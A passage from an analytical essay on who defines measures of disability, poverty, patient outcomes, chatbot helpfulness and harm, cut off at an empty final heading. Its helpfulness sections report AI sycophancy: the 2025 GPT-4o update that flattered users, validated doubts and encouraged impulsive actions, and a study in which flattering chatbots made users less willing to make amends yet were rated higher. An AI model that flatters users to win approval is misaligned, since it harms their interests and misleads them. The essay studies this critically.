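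*Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* (Ferrari, Charlson and colleagues, 2013) describes how the method changed. Experts set the weights for the 1990 edition of the study by deliberation. The 2010 edition used answers from 14,710 people in population surveys across five countries and another 16,328 people online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and chose the healthier one. Statisticians then converted these choices into weights, using additional questions about the value of health programmes to fix the scale between 0 and 1.

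Taylor, an eye specialist, blames the wording for the fall. Earlier questions had asked who was "more disabled", but the new ones asked who was "less healthy". Many respondents reasoned that blind people are perfectly healthy and just can't see. That is a sensible answer, and plenty of blind people would presumably agree.

The years of healthy life lost to a condition in one year are the number of people who have it multiplied by the weight. For 1,000 blind people, before any adjustment for other illnesses they may have, the three weights give these results:

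| Source of the weight | Weight | Healthy years lost per 1,000 blind people per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early estimates | about 0.6 | 600 |
| Public surveys for 2010 | 0.195 | 195 |
| WHO revision | 0.338 | 338 |

The change from the first weight to the second reduced the measured burden of blindness by about two thirds, although it restored no one's sight. The WHO's revision then raised the weight by 73%, from 0.195 to 0.338. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* (Burton, Ramke and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 43 million people were blind in 2020. For that many people, the difference between the WHO's weight and the one it replaced is about six million healthy years every year.

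The weight also affects how blindness compares with other conditions. Ferrari and colleagues give major depression an average weight of 0.23, after allowing for mild and symptom-free cases. A thousand people with depression therefore lose 230 healthy years, more than a thousand blind people lose under the survey weight but fewer than under the WHO's. The weight can also change funding decisions. If an eye clinic spent $100,000 to give 1,000 blind people one year of sight, each healthy year gained would cost about $513 under the survey weight, $296 under the WHO's and $167 under the original. Taylor says these weights and rankings are important tools for winning government money, so eye specialists have an interest in a high figure.

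Between the first weight and the second, the public replaced the experts and the subject of the question changed from disability to health. The published weights don't show how much of the fall came from each change. To separate the two, researchers would have to put both questions to both groups. Taylor's explanation is plausible because it matches the reasons respondents gave, but the case doesn't prove that the public thinks blindness matters less than experts do.

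The surveys also show how limited a very large consultation can be. More than 31,000 people took part, but they could only choose between descriptions that others had written. Mental health experts, for example, wrote the descriptions of depression. Respondents who thought "healthy" was the wrong word could not say so, and their answers still went into the average. The resulting figure may be a fair measure of how unhealthy people consider the blind to be, but it is a poor guide to how much a society should spend on restoring sight, the use that matters most to Taylor. On Messick's theory, the same score can be valid for one of these purposes and invalid for the other.

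Few members of the public are blind, so they are not the affected people either. Health economists have repeatedly found that people who live with a condition tend to rate it as less bad than people who only imagine having it. Those who imagine it may think mostly about the moment of loss, while those who have it have learned to manage and have other things in their lives. A weight set by blind people might therefore be lower than the public's, which would make it harder for eye clinics to raise money. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, since a low weight may reflect either lowered expectations or real knowledge of a life that outsiders wrongly pity.

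The pattern doesn't hold for every comparison. In Baune and Christensen's survey, people recovering from depression reported more difficulty than doctors did, though doctors are a different group from the general public. Knowing that affected people will be consulted is therefore not enough to predict whether a measure of harm will go up or down.

### Dimensions of poverty

Poverty measures have mostly counted what people lack. The World Bank's best-known figure is the number of people living on less than a fixed amount per day. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index is broader. It records whether households are deprived in health, education and living standards, for example whether they lack clean water or have a child out of school. Both measure things that a survey can check.

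In 2019, the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World and the University of Oxford published *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, a study of what poverty consists of. Research teams in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States used a method that ATD Fourth World calls the merging of knowledge. People living in poverty, practitioners such as social workers, and academics first worked in separate groups, each describing poverty from its own experience. The groups then compared their accounts, argued about the differences and produced a joint list. Starting separately gives people in poverty time to form a view before they have to defend it in front of professionals.

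The list has nine dimensions. Three are familiar from earlier measures: insufficient and insecure income, lack of decent work, and material and social deprivation. Three describe what being poor is like: disempowerment, suffering in body, mind and heart, and the constant struggle to get by and resist. The other three describe how others treat people in poverty: institutional maltreatment, social maltreatment and unrecognised contributions.

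An index of household deprivation can't measure most of the last six dimensions. Suppose a benefits office starts treating its claimants with contempt but pays them the same amount. Their income, housing and schooling stay the same, so the index doesn't change, even though one of the nine dimensions has worsened.

The study shows that people in poverty, professionals and academics in very different countries could agree on a much wider definition of poverty than the standard ones. Academics already knew about at least some of the additional dimensions. Amartya Sen, for example, had written about the shame of poverty in the 1980s. Official measures left such dimensions out partly because they are difficult to count, and the study itself produced a list of dimensions, not a weighted index. The participants may have contributed by insisting that these dimensions are central to poverty, when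 experts had treated them as side effects.

### How often patients help to write health questionnaires

Health researchers have hundreds of questionnaires that ask patients about their own symptoms, functioning or quality of life. These questionnaires, usually called patient-reported outcome measures, are meant to capture the patient's point of view. Wiering, de Boer and Delnoij (2016), in *Patient involvement in the development of patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed how developers had produced 193 of them between 1980 and 2014.

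| Part played by patients | Share of the 193 questionnaires |
| --- | --- |
| Helped to develop the questions | 58.5% |
| Checked that the questions were understandable | 50.8% |
| Helped to decide what to measure | 10.9% |
| Took part in all three stages | 6.7% |
| No part at all | 25.9% |

Developers were thus about five times as likely to ask patients for help with the questions as to ask them what the questionnaire should measure. Wiering and colleagues reached even the 10.9% only by widening the category, because they found no case in which developers simply asked patients which outcome to measure. The widened category includes 19 questionnaires where patients helped break down an outcome that developers had already chosen, and two where developers accepted suggestions of any kind. Patients took part more often after 2010 than in the five years before, but not significantly more often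 than before 2005.

Most early core outcome sets were also developed without patients, but this changed quickly. Williamson and colleagues report that only 44 of the 227 sets published by the end of 2014 (19%) had included patients as participants, compared with 88% of the 127 sets under development in April 2016. Even when patients are included, they can be a small minority. In the published sets where patients and clinicians worked together, patients made up between 4% and 50% of the participants.

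A newer review on cancer, *Incorporating patients' input in the development and validation of patient-reported outcome measures* (Shakhnenko, Hovsepyan and colleagues, 2026), found 34 studies in which patients had helped to develop or validate a questionnaire. Patients worked on the questions in 76% of the studies and took part in every phase in 35%. These figures aren't comparable with the much lower ones in the earlier review, because Shakhnenko and colleagues left out any study that hadn't involved patients. They also complain that authors often write "patient involvement" without explaining what the patients did. Some use the phrase for answering an interviewer's questions and others for making decisions as a member of the team.

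Official standards now expect some input from patients. COSMIN, an international initiative that publishes standards for health questionnaires, explains how to use patients' views to judge content validity, which means whether the questions are relevant, cover everything important and make sense to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance for companies that want to use a questionnaire to support a claim on a medicine's label. Researchers often describe patient involvement as an FDA requirement, though one developer pointed out that the guidelines are not strict rules and leave room for interpretation. Developers can satisfy both bodies by interviewing patients but making every decision themselves, which is well short of coproduction.

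### Whether involvement makes a measure better

After their review, Wiering, de Boer and Delnoij (2017) interviewed 24 developers who had involved patients in at least two stages of the work, including the developer who described the FDA's guidelines. All of them said they would involve patients again, and one compared leaving patients out to doing research without a statistician.

Diabetes specialists used to think that a mild episode of low blood sugar hardly mattered, because the patient could drink a glass of orange juice and recover. But patients told one developer that they felt terrible for 20 hours afterwards. Another developer forgot to ask whether treatment had changed patients' medication, and noticed only because some patients wrote on the form that they had been able to stop taking it.

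The EQ-5D is a general questionnaire about five aspects of health. NICE, which assesses new treatments for England's health service, asks drug companies for EQ-5D results. One developer said that people who have lost most of their sight to macular disease can appear perfectly healthy on the questionnaire, because none of the five aspects captures their sight loss. A drug that saved their sight might therefore appear to have no benefit.

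Shakhnenko and colleagues describe a similar case in cancer care. A team was writing a questionnaire about swallowing for people who have had their voice box removed. Patients raised an altered sense of smell, dry mouth and self-consciousness while eating, none of which the clinicians had identified.

These examples all show patients adding content, but they don't show that the longer questionnaires performed better, for example by detecting treatment effects more reliably, predicting who would need further care or persuading more people to fill them in. Wiering and colleagues reasonably say that leaving patients out may harm validity and response rates, but neither their review nor their interviews measured the effect. The developers they interviewed had also put a lot of time and money into involving patients, which gave them a reason to think it worthwhile. Of the 16 developers they approached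 who hadn't involved patients, only three took part in the study.

Some of those three had lacked the time or money to involve patients, and some had expected to gain nothing from it. One said that patients in earlier projects had added several new aspects, but that many of these were individuals' subjective impressions and made no significant difference to the questionnaire. If this is common, involving patients may often lengthen the list of aspects without changing the scores much.

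Two separate teams listed what childhood asthma trials should measure, which made for something close to an experiment. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society asked an expert panel, while other researchers surveyed clinicians and interviewed parents and children. According to Williamson and colleagues, the two lists overlapped but were not identical.

Some of the difference between the asthma lists may come from the methods used rather than from patient involvement, since other lists differ for reasons unrelated to patients. Two projects on sexual dysfunction in women, one a literature review that experts criticised and the other a series of surveys, chose the same main outcome but different secondary ones. Two rheumatology organisations used different methods for lupus and reached very similar results, except that one recommended some additional outcomes. Williamson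 and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether different methods lead to different conclusions.

There is little evidence that involving patients improves how a measure performs. There is good evidence that patients notice missing subjects and some evidence that professionals then agree with them, but almost none comparing the accuracy of measures written with and without patients, more because few studies have been done than because the results were disappointing. Researchers could fill the gap by giving the same patients both versions of a questionnaire and checking which one better predicted an outcome everybody cares about, such as whether they were back at work a year later, though this would still require agreement on which outcome to predict.

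Cheaper methods may catch some of the same omissions. In one study that Shakhnenko and colleagues describe, researchers compared two established questionnaires with the subjects that women with breast cancer wrote about in their blogs, and most of the subjects matched. Reading blogs gives patients no say and misses people who don't write them, but it can show whether a questionnaire has obvious gaps. Researchers who only want to find missing content may not need a full partnership, which the developers described as slow, expensive and sometimes upsetting for everyone involved.

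### Subjects that patients avoid

Williamson and colleagues strongly favour involving patients, but they acknowledge that health professionals have identified subjects that patients were reluctant to discuss in focus groups, such as sexual health. A team that had relied on the focus groups alone might have left sexual health out of the measure.

*Determining core quality of life outcomes for patients with vulvar cancer* found that sexual functioning was important to almost all the patients and professionals who took part. Patients wanted help with sexual problems, but the subject had not always come up during their treatment. Both groups said that sexuality begins with feeling comfortable looking at and touching one's own body. The questionnaires the researchers had shown to patients did not cover this.

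The setting probably explains much of the difference, since few people want to describe their sex lives to a group of strangers. Wiering and colleagues conclude from their interviews that one-to-one conversations are more suitable for intimate or taboo subjects, while focus groups are cheaper and better at revealing what most people think. Even a private interview may not be enough, since one developer studying a subject that was taboo in a particular culture found that relatives sometimes stopped patients who were willing to talk.

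Another option is the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and can then change their own. Nobody has to speak in front of the others, and a forceful person can't take over. *Standardizing patient-reported outcomes across diseases* describes a Delphi survey in four European countries that looked for outcomes relevant to many illnesses. The organisers' search of published research had not turned up sexuality, but health professionals and patients both asked for it, and it went on the list.

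The literature search, the focus groups and the existing questionnaires in these studies each missed something about sex, for different reasons. Published research reflects what earlier researchers thought worth measuring, and people in focus groups may leave out what they don't want to say in front of others. Consulting only professionals would have avoided the second problem but not the first. The same difficulty could easily arise with chatbots, since people ask them about sex, debt and suicidal thoughts partly because they don't want to discuss these subjects with another person. Users discussing harmful replies as a group might never mention the conversations in which a bad reply would hurt them most.

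## Helpfulness: the user's verdict and the user's interest

Patients who help write a questionnaire may spend months working out what matters to them, whereas chatbot users usually judge a reply within seconds, by clicking a thumbs-up or picking the better of two answers. Developers train and test models on judgements like these and often call the result helpfulness. But a click shows only that someone liked a reply, and people sometimes like replies that don't help them.

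### Four things called helpfulness

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to proofread her resignation letter, which gives 20 March as her last day. Earlier in the conversation she pasted in her contract, under which the company pays an annual bonus only to people it still employs on 31 March. "Helpful" could mean at least four things here.

| Sense of "helpful" | What would count | How a tester could find out |
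| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing what was asked | The reply corrects the spelling and changes nothing else | Compare the reply with the request |
| Pleasing the user | The reply corrects the spelling and tells her that her boss never deserved her | Ask her to rate it |
| Serving the user's interests | The reply corrects the spelling and points out that leaving 11 days early will cost her the bonus | Judge the reply by what matters to her |
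| Improving an outcome | She ends up better off than she would have been without the reply | Follow her up, and compare her with similar people who got no such reply |

The warning about the bonus might annoy her, especially if she has already decided to leave, so she might rate that reply lower than the flattering one. She might also ignore it, in which case the reply served her interests without improving anything. Her interests also aren't obvious from the contract. If the job is making her ill, 11 more days of it could harm her more than the bonus would help. Mentioning the date and letting her choose is good either way, unlike changing the date in the letter for her.

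Most tests don't measure helpfulness in the fourth sense. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using a system. Benchmarks measure the first kind. To find out whether AI assistants improve people's work, evaluators have to study people using them, because some effects don't show up in any single reply. In their rail example, Holmes and colleagues ask whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing critical skills, which could happen even if the employees rated every answer highly.

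### What the raters were asked

Anthropic's 2021 paper on a general language assistant defined helpfulness mainly in the first sense. Under its definition, the assistant should make a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question, as concisely as possible. It should also ask for missing details and redirect ill-informed requests, which serves the user's interests to a small extent.

A year later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) made helpfulness a training target. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, asking for help with tasks of their own choosing. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the better one. The researchers said they were not trying to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit.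 The crowdworkers' choices agreed with those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

The researchers then trained a second model, called a preference model, to give each reply a number *r* that predicts these choices. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

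If the two numbers are equal, each reply has a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The chatbot then learns, by trial and error, to write replies with a high *r*.

This method needs no definition of helpfulness, but *r* combines everything that affects raters' choices. Suppose those choices depend equally on how useful a reply is and how flattering it is. A reply that is one point less useful than its rival but two points more flattering leads by one point, so it wins 73% of the time. The choices alone don't show why it won, and training will push the chatbot towards flattery whenever that is the easier way to raise *r*.

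### What the companies say now

Anthropic now has a much fuller definition. In the document that it uses to train its models and describe how they should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, reject "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" as an account of helpfulness. They list five things for the model to consider:

- **Immediate desires**, or what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several.
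- **Final goals**, the reasons for the request. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should mention other bugs it notices.
- **Background desiderata**, or unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language.
- **Autonomy**, the user's right to decide matters within their own life, even if the model disagrees.
- **Wellbeing**, including the user's long-term flourishing.

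The first three are mostly about properly understanding what was asked and doing it. The last two are about interests, and they can conflict, as the resignation letter shows. The constitution also discourages flattery and unhealthy dependence. It accepts reliance on the model that users "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

Under the constitution, Claude also owes helpfulness to operators, the businesses that build products on it, and should generally trust them more than users. Askell and colleagues imagine an airline that tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather. If a passenger is worried about a storm, the chatbot should say that it can't discuss the weather, since the airline may have a good reason for the rule. A grader working from the constitution could mark that reply as helpful, but the passenger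 would probably give it a thumbs-down.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. An earlier version listed "Maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" among its general principles (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is called helpfulness, but the first comes close, because OpenAI describes it as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them.

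The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats both flattery and paternalism as failures. It criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes much of the document but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

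Employees wrote most of both documents. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic led the writing of the constitution, which also credits three other named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but OpenAI decides which ones to make. OpenAI acknowledges that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that a more intelligent model would not settle it.

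*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI uses to score how well its models follow its own Model Spec. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A reply that supplies the plan complies with the Spec and one that first asks the user to justify the business violates it, though many doctors would score the two replies the other way round.

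Both companies have therefore moved away from the user's immediate verdict and towards what the user would want after some thought, which is harder to measure. A tester can ask users what they think now and again next month, but a grader reading a transcript has to guess what they would endorse on reflection.

### Whether ratings already give users a say

User ratings have a good claim to be democratic. People rate replies to their own questions by their own standards rather than an expert's. Far more people can take part than could attend a workshop, including those who would never want to attend one. On this view, users already define helpfulness, and coproduction would replace their verdict with that of a small committee.

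Supporters of life satisfaction surveys argue similarly, and Alexandrova and Fabian's reply applies here too. Respondents answer the question, but nobody asks them whether it was the right one. The woman with the resignation letter can give the warning about her bonus a thumbs-down, but she can't tell the developer to ask her again in April, to count money lost, or to stop treating her click as a measure of how much the chatbot helped her. The developer also decides whether raters can answer "neither", whether someone who uses the chatbot all day counts for more than someone who uses it once, and what the model learns from the results. A comment box lets users say more, but nobody has to act on what they write.

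The raters may not even be users in the ordinary sense. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study were paid to have conversations, and many probably had no real need for the answers, so they could rate a recipe, for example, without ever having to cook it.

Ratings are still useful, because users know better than any outside grader whether a reply addressed what they meant, and a run of bad ratings usually indicates a real fault. Asking the same people again a week later would bring their answers closer to their interests, because some of them would have acted on the advice by then, but it would give them no more control over the measure. It would also miss problems when users never discover that the advice was wrong, or when they have learned to expect little after long experience of poor service, which is known as adaptive preferences.

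### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

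The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, since users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. The company's checks before release had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers at the company had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

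The episode is good evidence that approval can rise while a model gets worse by its own developer's standards. It doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings did, because OpenAI didn't isolate their effect from that of the other changes. Many of the people who complained publicly about the flattery were users, so the episode doesn't simply show that experts know better than users. Those users could object to the model's general manner, whereas a rating covers only one reply.

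In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects users. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

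People who got the sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated those replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who judged the two chatbots by user ratings, or by how many people came back, would have chosen the sycophantic one.

The experiments measured what people intended to do straight after reading the replies, so they can't show how many friendships suffered. They also rest on the value judgement that being less willing to make amends is a bad result. This is reasonable for most quarrels, but some people apologise too readily, and someone who has just left a violent partner may be better off without a reconciliation. In the live experiment, nobody heard the other person's side. Whether a participant ought to have apologised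 depends partly on that other person's interests, which a measure of helpfulness to the user leaves out.

Even so, participants probably gave the higher ratings because people enjoy being told they are right and don't discount for it when they judge advice. If taking the user's side had been good for most participants, their ratings would be no cause for concern, but it would then be odd that human advisers took the user's side so much less often.

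### Physicians as the judges

If users' verdicts are unreliable, experts might supply better ones. Medicine suits this approach because physicians know things that patients don't and broadly agree on many of them. *HealthBench* (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, most of them artificial. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should include or avoid. The 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria.

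Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for avoiding jargon, and deducts 6 for suggesting that treatment can wait. A reply that does the first two but uses jargon gets 16 points out of 20, or 80%.

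When OpenAI released the benchmark in May 2025, its o3 model scored highest, at 60%, while GPT-4o scored 32%. The researchers also found that the automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This suggests that the grading is reliable but doesn't show that the rubrics contain the right criteria.

Nearly three quarters of the criteria concern accuracy or completeness, while about 8% concern communication quality and 4% following the user's instructions. The physicians therefore measured something close to the user's medical interests and gave much less attention to whether the reply did what was asked. In another test, physicians tried to improve on replies from the newest models, but their versions didn't score higher. The models may have been very good, or the rubrics may reward a thoroughness that physicians don't practise themselves, perhaps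 because they know patients stop listening.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

A reply can be accurate and complete and still leave someone with the wrong idea of what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios describing somebody with symptoms, and 1,298 people in the UK had to say what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine.

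| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the scenario directly (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure, although a buyer who looked only at how the models performed on their own would have expected a large benefit.

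The transcripts suggest several reasons. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out relevant information, understandably, because people with no medical training don't know which symptoms matter. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition, but alongside wrong ones, and users didn't reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

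The researchers also tried replacing the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. This is a problem for developers who test long conversations with simulated users, as Anthropic does in its safety tests.

The study's participants were acting out a written scenario and weren't ill or frightened themselves. The three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the figures aren't a reliable estimate of how people would do with a chatbot in late 2026. The finding that should last longer is that a test can't show whether ordinary users will supply the facts if it gives the model all of them at once.

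### What patients could add to the rubric

Patients could help most by explaining what happens between reading a reply and acting on it. They could say which phrases they didn't understand, which warnings were so alarming or so routine that they stopped reading, and which advice depended on having a car, a free afternoon or a doctor they could reach by phone. They might also know what people leave out of a first message, and why. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may mention it only if asked directly, so patients might want to give a tactful follow-up question more points than physicians would.

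They could also change the weights. If patients raised plain language from 4 points to 8 in the chest pain rubric, the reply in dense medical language would still earn 16 points, but out of 24 instead of 20, so its score would fall from 80% to 67%. Physicians might object that a confusing reply that tells someone to go to hospital is far better than a clear one that doesn't. Patients could reply that people who can't understand the advice may not go.

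Patients usually can't tell whether a dose is safe or whether a reply has overlooked a rare but dangerous condition. The participants who failed to name the right condition would have struggled to notice that the chatbot hadn't named it either. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that patients might also prefer replies that reassure them. A panel that discussed the criteria beforehand, without seeing particular replies, would be less prone to this bias than one that rated replies as they came in.

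Even patients and physicians working together could not establish from a chatbot's replies alone that it improves people's health. That requires comparing people who use it with people who don't. Such studies could also test the rubrics. Researchers could score the conversations from a randomised trial twice, once with the physicians' rubric and once with a version that patients had helped to write, and see which score better predicted whether people then made the right decision. Patients and physicians would agree on the right decision in an emergency like a bleed on the brain, but they might disagree when a patient is choosing between another round of chemotherapy and a few good months at home. In that case, somebody would first have to define a good outcome.

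## Harm: how judgements differ with who is asked

*Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an event harms a person overall if and only if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than they would otherwise have gone. On this account, a chatbot that tells someone with a bleed on the brain to lie down in a dark room harms them if they would otherwise have gone to hospital and recovered. Because the comparison is with what would have happened without the advice, a chatbot benefits a patient if its advice slows their decline, even if they are in a worse state than last month.

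An annotator reading a transcript can't see what the user would have done without the reply, so any rating of whether it left someone worse off is partly a guess. People also call some things harmful that leave nobody worse off. Two annotators who rate the same reply differently may therefore disagree about its effects, or they may mean different things by harm.

### A problem for the counterfactual account

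Philosophers often object to the account with cases of preemption, in which one bad event happens just before another would have. In an example Hanna discusses, Batman dies of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Because he would have died anyway, the account seems to imply that the heart attack didn't harm him, which most people find hard to accept.

Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for a weapon that the user would have found through a web search a minute later. The victim is no worse off than if the chatbot had refused, but most safety testers would mark the reply as a failure.

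Hanna replies that the heart attack, though not harmful overall, was harmful in some respects, because it was painful and was one of a group of events that together deprived Batman of the rest of his life. For free acts, Hanna changes the comparison. If an angry man chokes a philosopher he would otherwise have dismembered, the simple account counts the choking as a benefit. Hanna instead compares the choking with what would have happened if the man hadn't tried to hurt anyone. By similar reasoning, a company couldn't excuse a demeaning chatbot by pointing out that it had nearly released a worse one.

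LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a newer objection, from a paper by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student in philosophy. Wingårdh accepts that counterfactual accounts are dominant but argues that they get most standard cases wrong. In most of them, Wingårdh says, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they wouldn't have been. Bad advice from a chatbot might be an example. Without it, the user could have asked a friend, searched the web or done nothing, and there may be no fact about which they would have done.

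### Harmed, wronged and offended

People can be wronged without being harmed. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who imagines letting himself into a stranger's home and napping in the bed, wearing clean pyjamas and a hairnet. He damages nothing and leaves no trace, but he clearly wrongs the owner. Similarly, an employee of an AI company who reads a user's private conversation out of curiosity, tells nobody and soon forgets it wrongs the user without harming them. Conversely, if a chatbot helps one applicant write a better letter, a rival may lose the job and so be harmed without being wronged.

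The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treated offence as an affront to people's sensibilities, meaning an experience they dislike, whatever their reasons. Bus passengers who have to sit across from a couple having sex are typically not harmed, but they may be entitled to take offence. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, argue that a person who calls something offensive needs a reason beyond their own reaction. On their view, somebody who can't stand bright orange ties has no complaint against a stranger who wears one, but somebody who is insulted does, because people have a claim not to be deliberately demeaned.

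Hate speech can harm, wrong and offend people at once, but the harm need not depend on the offence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Harm in Hate Speech*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech harms people by damaging their dignity, so that they lose the assurance that others will treat them justly in daily life. Someone who isn't offended by a hateful leaflet about their religion could still lose that assurance if their neighbours believe it.

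### What a toxicity or safety label records

Perspective API is a free tool that scores online comments, and its operators will shut it down at the end of December 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is much closer to offence than to harm. The definition could include a foul-mouthed argument about football but exclude a courteous post that persuades landlords not to rent to immigrants.

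A safety label usually doesn't record whether a reply left anyone worse off. Anthropic's harmless response rate, for example, measures how often replies followed a rule that someone wrote to prevent harm.

Hanna notes a tendency to "moralize" harm, that is, to call an act harmful more readily if it seems wrong or badly motivated. An annotator who rates a post as very harmful may therefore be predicting its effects or simply condemning it.

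### Members and outsiders judging the same posts

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared in-group and out-group annotators directly in *ModelCitizens*. They took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. A language model wrote hostile and harmless conversations around the statements, bringing the total to 6,822 posts. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and scores above 3 counted as toxic. In all, 828 annotators in the United States gave about 40,000 ratings.

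Outsiders and members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders fail to recognise harm that members identify, and "amplified harm" when outsiders see harm in a post that members consider benign. Amplified harm was more common overall, particularly for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. The exception was posts about Asian people, where missed harm was more common. The two were more balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

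Chance explains at least some of the 27.5% disagreement, because the panels were small. Suppose 30% of people would call a certain post toxic, both inside the group and outside it. A random panel of three then has a 21.6% chance of a majority for "toxic", so two such panels reach different verdicts about 34% of the time (2 × 0.216 × 0.784). If 20% of people would call the post toxic, the panels differ about 19% of the time. With enough borderline posts, a rate of 27.5% could arise without any difference between the groups. A second panel of group members for each post would have shown how much of the disagreement was chance.

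The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often, and for most groups one was more common than the other. Suvarna and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between the two sides' ratings. They suggest that greater sensitivity towards some groups in the US leads outsiders to overestimate harm, but they didn't test this explanation.

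When annotators saw a post as part of a conversation, they disagreed less on posts about Asian and Black people and more on posts about the other six groups. A label can therefore depend on how much of the conversation the testers choose to show.

By contrast, an earlier survey found that groups historically at risk of harassment, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. So were people who had been harassed themselves. The survey, reported by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan.

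Both results can be true. Kumar and colleagues drew comments at random, so most of them presumably weren't about the annotator's own group. A lesbian might be more likely than most people to call an abusive comment toxic, but less likely to say the same of a blunt remark about lesbians that outsiders find ambiguous. A developer who replaced general annotators with members of at-risk groups could get a higher or a lower toxicity score, depending on which comments the new annotators judged.

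### What predicts a rating of harm

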